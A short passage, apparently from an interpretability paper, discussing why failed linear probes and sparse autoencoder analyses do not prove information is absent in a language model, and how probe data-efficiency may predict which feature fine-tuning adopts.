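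A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. The failure shows only that this probe, with this training procedure and number of labels, did no better than guessing from the label proportions. More labels, better regularisation, a nonlinear probe or a probe on another token's vector might succeed. Sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation. Barez and colleagues point out that if a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in a fine-tuned model but not in the original, the original may still have representations that could steer it towards the same behaviour. To conclude that information is absent, we need a reason why no function of the vector could recover it, as there is for later words in a left-to-right model.

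A model does not necessarily rely on a property that is easy to extract, as Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers show. Lovering and colleagues' results instead support a prediction about the model after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data fit two features equally well, the model will probably adopt the one that it learns to detect from less data. A codelength for one feature alone is often not enough to make this prediction.
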